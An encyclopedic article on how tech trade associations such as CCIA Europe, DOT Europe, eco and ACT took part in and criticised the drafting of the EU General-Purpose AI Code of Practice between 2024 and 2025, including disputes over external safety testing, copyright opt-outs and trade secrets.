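# Tech trade associations and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

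## How the Code was drafted and how trade associations took part

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. It supplements the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, whose duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, appointed them and ran the process, and close to 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Trade associations, which represent companies or national industry federations before lawmakers and regulators, took part and also criticised the drafts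 in public.

Article 56 of the Act makes the AI Office responsible for having a code written that details the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 53, every provider (a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, according to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited applications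 to take part in the drafting. Providers that do not rely on the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations and left the provisions underspecified, so the drafting of the Code mattered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point and argues that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent". Companies would still have had duties under the Act if the Code had failed. Article 56(9), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the Commission may write common rules itself if no adequate code exists by 2 August 2025.

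### From the call to the final text

The AI Office set up four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, group 2 the identification and assessment of systemic risks, group 3 technical measures against those risks, and group 4 providers' internal risk management. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as unpaid chairs or vice-chairs, provided they had no financial interest that might affect their impartiality. The chairs wrote the drafts. Participants commented on each draft in meetings and in writing, and the chairs decided how to handle the comments, since the call for participation did not provide for a vote.

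The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page carried a running timetable, and press releases supply the remaining dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens applications and a public consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary (the meeting of all participants), online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft; comments due by 28 November |
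| 19 December 2024 | Second draft; comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft; comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The Code was originally due in April 2025, but the AI Office soon moved the date to May. The third draft was about three weeks late. The process then ran past 2 May, the Act's deadline for a code, and the final text left providers roughly three weeks before their duties began. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the Code was published, complained of "months of major delays and missed deadlines".

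### The associations

CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Washington-based Computer & Communications Industry Association. Axios' *Big Tech's shifting lobbying army* (2019) names Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon as members in a sentence that does not mention Apple, but membership may have changed by the time drafting began five years later. DOT Europe, formerly EDiMA, represents online platforms. The undated profile in AALEP's *Biggest Tech Associations Representing Digital Companies* lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft as members of EDiMA. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is another American association, and the corporate-ties database LittleSis lists Google as a member.

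DigitalEurope is harder to classify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has repeatedly described it as a voice of "Big Tech". DigitalEurope (2026) rejected the label on 23 February 2026, in a reply to reports about later digital laws and social media, not the Code. It counted 43 national associations and 120 corporate members, in sectors from machinery to healthcare, with one vote each and the same fee for every company. (A newer count, in DigitalEurope's *Mission & Values*, has 45 and 134.) The reply is good evidence that large technology companies cannot outvote the rest, but weaker evidence on who supplies the expertise for a paper about frontier models, since DigitalEurope did not say which members develop them. Most of its members presumably buy or build on such models, and Article 53 entitles those firms to information from providers,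 so the membership has interests on both sides of some points.

BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations, covers the whole economy. National bodies include Germany's Bitkom and eco, which represents internet companies. ACT | The App Association presented itself in the drafting as an advocate for small firms, and Allied for Startups speaks for start-up organisations across Europe. One company can belong to several associations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, lists CCIA, eco and the Business Software Alliance among its memberships, for example. A long list of associations may therefore represent fewer separate companies than it seems to.

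### Which doors were open to associations

Anyone could respond to the summer 2024 consultation. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), an American trade association with nearly 400 member companies, reported that it did. The Commission received more than 430 responses. The chairs based the first draft on these and on the first provider workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

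Associations could join the plenaries and working groups if they were in the EU's Transparency Register, had existing or planned operations in the Union, and could prove that the Code would affect their members or activities. Those admitted had little opportunity to speak. According to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the AI Office planned to give "a balanced set of stakeholders" time to speak and to offer everyone else interactive tools. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory, for its *Coded for Privileged Access*, that they submitted questions in advance through the platform Slido, others voted the questions up, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could send emojis but could not unmute themselves or type in a chat.

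Associations had more room to comment in writing. After each draft, the AI Office sent out a long survey that allowed one response per organisation and up to 2,000 characters per comment. Respondents could also rate measures on a scale from deleting them to leaving them nearly unchanged. In its completed form, for example, ACT (2024) asked for templates and lighter duties for small firms, and wrote nothing under most of the copyright sub-measures. The AI Office promised to keep responses confidential, so the public can read only those that respondents chose to release.

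Interest in the surveys seems to have fallen. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher who filed an access-to-documents request through AsktheEU in December 2025, listed the Commission as holding about 354 forms on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Some of the drop may be due to a separate form that the AI Office ran for working group 2 on the second and third drafts. Short deadlines probably contributed too. Corporate Europe Observatory heard that many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, and small associations can't have had many more.

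The provider workshops were for companies only. Providers could "discuss directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs", according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The sessions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it. Applicants had to show that they met the Act's definition of a provider. The call covered associations under a separate heading and did not invite them to these workshops. By late March 2025 the AI Office had reached its fourth round of them.

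Associations could lobby national governments without going through a formal process. They had reason to write to ministries because member states followed the drafting through the AI Board, a body of their representatives that would also assess the finished Code. BusinessEurope submitted a paper to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. Google and Microsoft sent member states confidential papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Companies also met the Commission privately, as Google did in January 2025. Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American firms had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The allegation deserves some weight because Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, but the piece is an opinion article and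 identifies no particular meeting. It does not mention associations among those who saw the text.

The associations' other activity was public. They issued press statements, alone or jointly. In Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, fifteen signatories, including Bitkom, asked for a simpler text. The European Tech Alliance published its principles on 27 February 2025, while the third draft was overdue, according to Agence Europe's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CCIA Europe ran an event series, the European AI Roundtable, which brought AI companies together with officials, academics and civil society.

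### Who had too much access

The roundtable took place on 16 October 2024, one week before the first provider workshop. Yann Padova, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati and co-author of a study on the Code, said there that reconciling almost 1,000 views would be hard and that the expertise of model developers had to take priority. He also wanted to exclude copyright law and internal risk management from the discussion as beyond the Act's scope, although the AI Office had already assigned those topics to groups 1 and 4. CCIA Europe's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) supported the call for priority, noting that providers were only 5% of the participants admitted. It argued that this "already risks contradicting the AI Act", because providers should "participate in the drawing-up" of codes while others only "may support" the process.

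CCIA is partly right. Article 56(3) of the EU AI Act uses those two different verbs, and a reader can fairly infer that legislators expected providers to be closer to the work. But CCIA added the "should" and left out national authorities. Under the article, the AI Office "may invite" both them and all providers to participate. This power gives providers no right to an invitation and sets no share of seats for anyone. The European Commission's *Recital 116*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is similarly permissive. Providers "could be invited", and the AI Office could consult civil society and others "where appropriate", so that codes take account of diverse perspectives. The AI Office did invite every eligible provider that applied. Providers were a small minority because few companies develop such models. Since there were no votes, this put them at no formal disadvantage.

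At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl made the opposite complaint. They reported that the provider workshops were closed to some 350 other organisations, and that fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the invitation list. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said organisers told them at that stage to expect only minor changes. Both groups behind the complaint are campaigners, and parts of their account rely on unnamed insiders, but their central finding does not, because the AI Office had announced the separate workshops in its July 2024 call.

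The AI Office had promised to share a record of each workshop with all participants, but sources told the investigators that it did not. Carvalho's later list shows that the Commission had five sets of workshop minutes in its files, but not whether participants ever received them.

Both sides' facts can be true, because one side counted participants and the other looked at access to the chairs. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the list, the list held a little over thirty names, or around 8% of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office admitted. CCIA's 5% presumably counts people. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It could be right about the headcount even though its staff had hours with the chairs that nobody from the other 350 organisations had. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told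 the investigators that the arrangement may have been a compromise in which the AI Office brought in civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* for Euronews. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call, which offered providers workshops in addition to their place in the plenary.

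Trade associations did not have access to the provider workshops. The 350 organisations without access included representatives of European companies and small businesses, as well as rights groups and academics. CCIA Europe, for example, had the same formal standing as the rights group Article 19. But an association whose members attended the workshops could learn from them how the chairs were thinking, within the limits of the Chatham House rule. No public document shows how much information was shared this way.

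### The complaint about the consultants

At the October roundtable Padova had also warned the AI Office against outsourcing its core responsibilities to consultants. The campaigners later had a related concern about the consultancies' commercial interests in AI. The Commission had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Insiders said the three organisations arranged meetings and handled stakeholders, but also reviewed or summarised the written comments that went to the chairs. Wavestone was helping Microsoft roll out its Copilot assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services.

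In early June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU bodies. They argued that the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera should have ruled both out under the Commission's own tender terms, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They told Table.Media that the Commission had not responded to their criticism in April (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). It is doubtful whether the ties legally amount to a conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create one, though he thought them politically problematic. In a 2020 case about another Commission contractor, the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have checked more carefully for conflicts of interest,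 and attributed the underlying problem to EU procurement rules too vague to catch most of them.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the consultants. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in spring 2026 she named three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration. The complaint about the consultants was not among them. The inquiry that relates to the Code came from a member of the European Parliament and concerns how providers report energy use.

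## What the associations objected to in the three drafts

The associations mainly objected that the drafts went beyond the AI Act's requirements. CCIA Europe raised this objection to the second draft in December 2024, and eco, DOT Europe and a group of Central and Eastern European federations raised it to the third in spring 2025. The text of the Act supports the objection better for some measures than for others.

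The chairs' texts appeared as the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The disputed measures changed as follows:

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
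| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for risks that meet set conditions | Default, unless the model is "sufficiently safe" |
| Outputs that infringe copyright | Reasonable measures | Best efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Crawling of pirate sites | Reasonable measures to avoid them | The same, for "widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts, for sites recognised as pirate by European courts or authorities |
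| Search visibility after an opt-out | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Summary of copyright policy | No such measure | Publication required | Publication encouraged |
| Small firms | Exempt from some copyright duties | Exempt from more of them | General principle of proportionality |

### External assessment

The first draft called for independent experts to test every model with systemic risk before deployment, though it also included a question for participants about when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act does not provide for such audits. The second draft would have required outside assessors for a particular risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess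 the risk itself. A provider that looked in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

CCIA Europe told the press that the second draft had resurrected "mandatory third-party assessment", which it said lawmakers had explicitly rejected. CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), issued the day the draft came out, cites no vote, amendment or earlier version of the Act, so the claim about lawmakers is hard to check. The first draft had already included external testing in a broader form, so the second draft had moved in CCIA's direction on this issue.

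The third draft tightened the rules again. It would have made outside assessment the default before release and required providers to facilitate it afterwards. CCIA called the requirement burdensome, according to Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. DOT Europe's policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, thought the draft "somewhat improved" but regretted that third-party assessment was still mandatory when the Act did not require it. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco argued that auditors with deep access could endanger trade secrets and the security of the models, and that providers had the expertise to test their own models and an interest in reducing the risks. In February, according to Agence Europe, the European Tech Alliance had asked only that external assessment be limited to appropriate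 cases, which is roughly what the second draft did.

Article 55(1) of the Act requires model testing with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not specify who must do the testing. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The associations are therefore right that the Act does not expressly require external testing.

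The chairs may still have been entitled to ask for external testing in the Code, which is meant to detail Article 55. Someone has to work out when such testing is appropriate. The chairs presented the second draft's conditions as their interpretation of Recital 114, and the conditions fit its wording well. The third draft's default is harder to defend on that basis, although it was not a universal duty because it made an exception for sufficiently safe models. The chairs could also reply that the Code is voluntary, but the AI Office might well measure providers that stay out against the Code anyway, which weakens that reply.

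The case for independent testing starts from a weakness in eco's argument. Providers want to avoid disasters, but they also lose money when a release is late, and the harms that the Act calls systemic fall largely on other people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered external assessment critical to meaningful scrutiny and welcomed the third draft for making it harder for providers to exempt themselves. Providers had told the chairs that the market for outside evaluation was still immature. The think tank interface replied, in effect, that a firm requirement would help create one by giving new evaluators the certainty they needed to enter. It proposed assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, which would partly address eco's worry about secrets.

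### Small and large developers

CCIA's other example of a rejected idea was "differentiated treatment between smaller and larger GPAI developers". The Act contradicts this, because Recital 109, which the second draft quotes in a footnote, says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) should have simplified ways to comply. The idea also wasn't new in December, since the first draft had already excused SMEs from the measure on infringing outputs and from talks on opt-out standards. CCIA may have been thinking of a formal tier that negotiators had dropped, but it didn't identify one.

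ACT | The App Association asked the chairs for more differentiation, the opposite of what CCIA wanted. In its November 2024 answers to the European Commission survey, it asked regulators to accept "tiered compliance based on organizational size and model risk" and to let SMEs redact proprietary information.

In March 2025, ACT told the European Commission that the third draft was better structured but too complex, and that its exemptions for SMEs and open-source models remained ill-defined. It also dismissed as unrealistic the suggestion that firms unable to meet an obligation should email the AI Office. The copyright section supports part of ACT's complaint. The second draft had attached many of its SME exemptions to key performance indicators, which were used to judge whether a provider had carried out a measure. When the chairs dropped the indicators, those exemptions disappeared too.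 SMEs also lost their exemption from handling rightsholders' complaints. eco added that small companies could find it hard to meet the qualifications that the safety section expected of evaluation teams, such as a PhD.

### The time allowed for comments

CCIA complained that stakeholders had "only 10 days" to review the first draft and that it was unclear how the chairs had dealt with hundreds of responses "within two weeks". Comments closed at noon on 28 November, 14 days after the draft came out, or ten working days counting the last morning. The second draft came out three weeks after comments closed, so "two weeks" is wrong in both calendar and working days, unless the chairs had to finish the text about a week before publication.

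The complaint still had substance. The chairs had many responses to review, and they wrote in the second draft that time had been short and that some parts might be unchanged only because they had not yet addressed them. CCIA asked the Commission for more time and said that members of the European Parliament shared its concerns about the process. For the third draft, the gap between the comment deadline and publication grew from three weeks to almost eight.

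### Copyright

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy, "in particular" to identify and respect opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technologies. All three drafts treated following robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers what not to access, as the minimum. They also required best efforts to respect other machine-readable opt-outs.

eco was content with robots.txt and wanted other protocols to become binding only after dialogue with providers. The Central and Eastern European federations' statement of 1 April 2025 went further and accepted other protocols only if model developers had agreed to them. Developers would then have a veto over how rightsholders opt out. That is hard to reconcile with a law that lets rightsholders choose any appropriate means and expects providers to keep up with the technology.

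Both submissions also proposed deleting the duty to limit memorisation, which happens when a model stores training material closely enough to reproduce it. They argued that neither the Act nor the Copyright Directive mentions it and that infringing output arises in AI systems, the products built on models. The third draft's copyright section also described the risk as one of downstream systems. But the objection is no more than arguable, because Article 53(1)(c) covers copyright law in general, not only the opt-outs it singles out, and a provider can influence during training how much its model memorises.

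In other objections, the associations misread the text. eco and the federations both criticised an obligation to ensure that an opt-out does not make a site harder to find in search engines. The first draft imposed this obligation on providers with a search engine, but the second and third only encouraged them to take appropriate measures. The federations also asked that checking the supplier's website or requesting information be enough for providers using someone else's dataset. The third draft gave those two steps as examples of reasonable efforts.

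eco's argument about territory has a different problem. It wanted the Code to make clear that EU law does not apply to training outside the Union. Recital 106 of the Act takes the opposite position on the copyright policy, which providers must have wherever the training takes place. Having relied on Recital 114 against external testing, eco could hardly dismiss a recital here. The first two drafts repeated the point from Recital 106 and the third left it out of the copyright section, but the omission did not change the Act.

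### Disclosure and trade secrets

CCIA said in December that the draft would jeopardise trade secrets, and in March that the transparency duties still threatened them. The Act already offers some protection. Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets in the documentation provided to firms that build on a model, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. The dispute was about how much detail the Code should require.

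The second draft required a longer list of information than the first, which partly supports CCIA's complaint. But it also reduced what competitors might learn. Downstream firms would have received the shares of training data that came from different sources under the first draft, whereas the second allowed only the AI Office and national authorities to request those figures, along with details of the training process and computing power.

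For the third draft, the chairs put the list into a Model Documentation Form. eco liked the form, especially its word limits, because they showed that short descriptions would be enough. But it found the questions on training data too detailed and called the duty to keep the information for ten years after a model's withdrawal excessive. It also questioned the need to share information about a model's architecture. That objection applies to the Act itself, since Annex XII requires providers to give downstream firms the model's architecture and number of parameters.

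Part of the Central and Eastern European federations' trade-secret argument concerned a different document, the public summary of training content. They opposed a proposal that the summary list the top internet domains from which a provider had collected data. The federations acknowledged that the AI Office was preparing the template for the summary separately.

### Firms that build on models, and open source

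ACT's members would mostly be receiving documentation, so in November 2024 it wanted providers to tell downstream firms about data requirements and intended uses, and to give them enough information to judge a tool's quality. The federations saw no legal basis for a measure on additional information for regulators and downstream firms, and wanted the chairs to delete it. Both positions came from industry, but ACT's would be better for a small app developer.

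Firms that fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes, also worried that they might become providers themselves. The drafts limited such a firm's duties to its own modification, but did not say how much modification would trigger those duties. eco argued that fine-tuning should not generally trigger them. *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), the joint statement signed by Bitkom and 14 other bodies, called for urgent clarity. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised separate guidance on firms that modify models.

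Fine-tuning was the only specific legal problem the joint statement raised. It called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" without mentioning copyright, trade secrets or external assessment. Perhaps leaving these out was necessary to get so many organisations to sign. The exact list of signatories is slightly uncertain. A copy on the Czech industry confederation's website includes the French association Numeum, while Allied for Startups lists Danish Entrepreneurs in its place. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted only twelve associations. Three signatories, from Poland, Slovakia and Czechia, also signed the far more detailed statement of 1 April.

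DigitalEurope signed neither text, and Kroet's report on the third draft does not quote it. If it took a public position on any of the drafts before July 2025, the press does not seem to have reported it. Some signatories of the joint statement, such as Bitkom, are national members of DigitalEurope, but their signatures did not commit the federation.

The associations differed mainly in how much they cared about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The Act exempts these models from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, and the third draft also exempted their providers from having to prohibit copyright-infringing uses. The Central and Eastern European federations considered this insufficient and objected to provisions on phased release and on responsibility for how others use a model, which they called impractical for open-source providers. eco wanted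 a clear definition of "fully open source model" and asked whether a model would still qualify if its terms excluded certain uses. ACT feared that vague exemptions would deter newcomers. Neither CCIA's December statement nor the comments by CCIA and DOT Europe that Kroet quoted in March mentioned the subject.

On 28 May, eco's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2025) reported a joint appeal by digital and industry associations, including the internet providers' federation EuroISPA. The associations again criticised external audits, extensive documentation and the unclear consequences for downstream firms.

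### Those who thought the third draft conceded too much

Rightsholders thought the same copyright section had been weakened. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Kroet that the draft raised the question whether "no code is better than this code". He argued that copyright law obliges AI companies to obtain lawful access, so asking them to try was not enough. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen, focused on pirate sites. Because courts are slow and pirate sites numerous, the group feared that developers could take almost anything from sites not yet officially recognised as pirate. The Code did have this gap, but the draft did not make such copying legal, because it left copyright law and its enforcement unchanged.

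The critics' phrase "reasonable efforts" describes a change to only one measure, the one on infringing outputs, which went from best to reasonable efforts between the second and third drafts. The first draft had also called for reasonable measures there. The standard for pirate sites and third-party data had been "reasonable" all along, but those measures became weaker because they covered less. For third-party data, the second draft called for assurances of copyright compliance, plausibility checks and sometimes random samples. The third called only for information on whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt.

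Civil society groups were more concerned about the list of risks. The second draft committed signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human oversight. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Kroet that the most serious risks to fundamental rights would remain optional. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first draft. eco praised the narrower focus on high-impact capabilities. The Central and Eastern European federations wanted further cuts because they considered manipulation impossible to assess at model level and loss of control largely theoretical.

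The Act can support either side on whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much less capable systems can discriminate too. The chairs could have moved discrimination for that legal reason, without any lobbying. CCIA had not asked for the change in its December statement, though some respondents may have done so in the confidential surveys.

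The changes to the copyright measures are similarly ambiguous. The third draft softened measures that CCIA had attacked, but the chairs explained the changes only as simplification and clarification. Industry liked the result, and so did COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain. It called the removal of the second draft's measure against similar outputs a significant improvement.

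The evidence that feedback caused a change is stronger for the second draft's revision of external assessment. The chairs wrote in that draft that the revision responded directly to feedback, and that providers in particular had feared a de facto pre-approval regime. They may have counted some associations among those providers, since the survey grouped providers with organisations acting on their behalf. The chairs also cited calls for stricter testing, which they partly met in the third draft, against the associations' wishes.

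## How the associations judged the final Code and sought a delay

In the final Code of 10 July 2025, the chairs kept external assessment as the default, relaxed some other safety commitments and made most copyright commitments firmer. CCIA Europe criticised the text the same day. Two weeks earlier it had asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act, and on 4 July the Commission had rejected a pause.

### The three chapters

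The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs of that chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text republished by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in the Code, of which three concern transparency and five copyright, so the other 32 apply only to those few companies. The chairs warned, however, that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it.

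*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a comparison of the final Code with the third draft by the law firm Freshfields, found more cautious language in the transparency chapter and more emphasis on trade secrets. Firms that build on a model can request information beyond the standard documentation only if they need it to understand the model or meet their own duties. Providers then normally have 14 days to answer. They must keep the documentation for ten years after the model's release. eco had objected to a period of ten years after the model's withdrawal.

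In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to exclude officially recognised pirate sites from their crawling, where the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to do so. They also commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing outputs. The chair told participants that the chapter no longer mentions memorisation because the term has no legal definition. The Central and Eastern European federations and eco had wanted the memorisation measure deleted, but its replacement is no weaker. Providers did gain from the removal of the measure on data collected by third parties. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair attributed this removal to criticism from every category of stakeholder.

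The safety chapter has 10 commitments instead of 16, mostly because the chairs merged some of them. They also dropped the third draft's minimum security requirement, a level called SL3, which the research organisation RAND had defined for keeping a model's parameters safe from well-resourced attackers other than states. Signatories now set and justify their own security goal, with SL3 as an optional reference. Some duties grew, such as keeping records of serious incidents, which providers must now do for five years instead of three.

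### When a provider can skip external assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the official safety chapter, requires that independent external evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, test a model. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that a provider must complete at least before releasing a model. The requirement applies to each risk separately, with two exceptions.

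A provider can skip external evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions must all hold:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, leaving aside a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
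- No known difference between the two models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have passed the full assessment and been reported to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models.

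The other exception is for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had proposed a search of the same length, four weeks.

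The first exception will mostly help providers releasing updates and less capable models. A model that is clearly better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities would need outside testing for cyberattack risk, even if its other risks were exempt. The second exception largely resolves the providers' worry that the market for evaluators is immature, since a shortage of evaluators cannot by itself block a release. Evaluators must also have security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need, which was eco's concern.

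### CCIA's verdict

CCIA Europe acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures "for greater clarity" but still found them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as its example. Requiring these evaluations by default does go further than the Act's wording. But "disproportionate" is harder to defend, because the rule covers perhaps 15 companies and has two exceptions, which CCIA did not mention.

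It was harsher about copyright. The section "has worsened", it said, because of "new disproportionate measures" outside the Act's remit, of which it gave three examples. All three were already in the European Commission's third draft. The final wording, in the copy of the copyright chapter on the Future of Life Institute's website, differs as follows:

| CCIA's example | Third draft | Final Code |
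|---|---|---|
| Complaint handling | A way for rightsholders to complain; signatories may refuse unfounded or excessive complaints | Also a commitment to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Search engines | Encouragement to ensure that an opt-out does not make content harder to find | Encouragement to ensure that an opt-out does not directly harm indexing |
| New opt-out mechanisms | Best efforts to follow protocols that meet set conditions | A full commitment to follow such protocols |

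The measure on search engines still only encourages signatories, and its wording is if anything narrower than before, so CCIA was wrong to speak of "specific requirements". The final Code kept the existing mechanism for complaints and added a commitment to act on them.

CCIA's best example is the opt-out mechanisms, though the process it called vague was not new either. Besides robots.txt, signatories must follow protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. The Code does not specify who decides when a protocol is generally agreed. That mattered less when providers only had to make their best efforts. The chairs changed this to a full commitment after rightsholders and COMMUNIA had asked for one, though they also added that a protocol must be technically implementable. COMMUNIA argued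 that robots.txt does not work well for music and films distributed through other companies' platforms.

CCIA did not mention the firmer commitments on pirate sites and infringing outputs, which could have strengthened its case that the section had worsened for providers. It also did not mention the deletion of the measure on third-party data, a change that favoured its members.

### Other associations

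ITI was more reserved. Its policy director Marco Leto Barone said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ITI would watch how the Commission and member states judged the Code's alignment with the Act. It also wanted clear guidelines that left companies enough time to comply.

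Enterprise software companies reacted most warmly. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed a more flexible text with better protection of trade secrets and "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". CCIA said on the same day that key measures still went beyond that scope. The two statements are compatible, since a text can improve and still go too far, but companies that belonged to both associations, as Cloudflare does, were represented by two rather different messages. The alliance still had concerns about some provisions, which it did not name. It also asked the Commission to adjust the timing because less than a month remained until the Code became "binding", although the duties about to bind companies were those in the Act, not the Code.

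DigitalEurope and DOT Europe do not seem to have published a reaction to the final text. Andrews quoted neither of them, nor BusinessEurope.

### How the Commission and Parliament replied

In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission argued that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that proved compliance in other ways. CCIA claimed instead that signing put a company at a disadvantage. The Code offers only limited legal certainty because, according to its safety chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The practical benefit was probably in supervision. According to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025), the Commission would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, which is more predictable than an open-ended inquiry.

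Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had co-led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that providers had won "important concessions" and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". The new security goal and the deleted measure on third-party data support his claim about concessions. He also said that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. On fundamental rights, this is partly true of discrimination, which the third draft had left optional. Signatories must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination when they identify risks, but it is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

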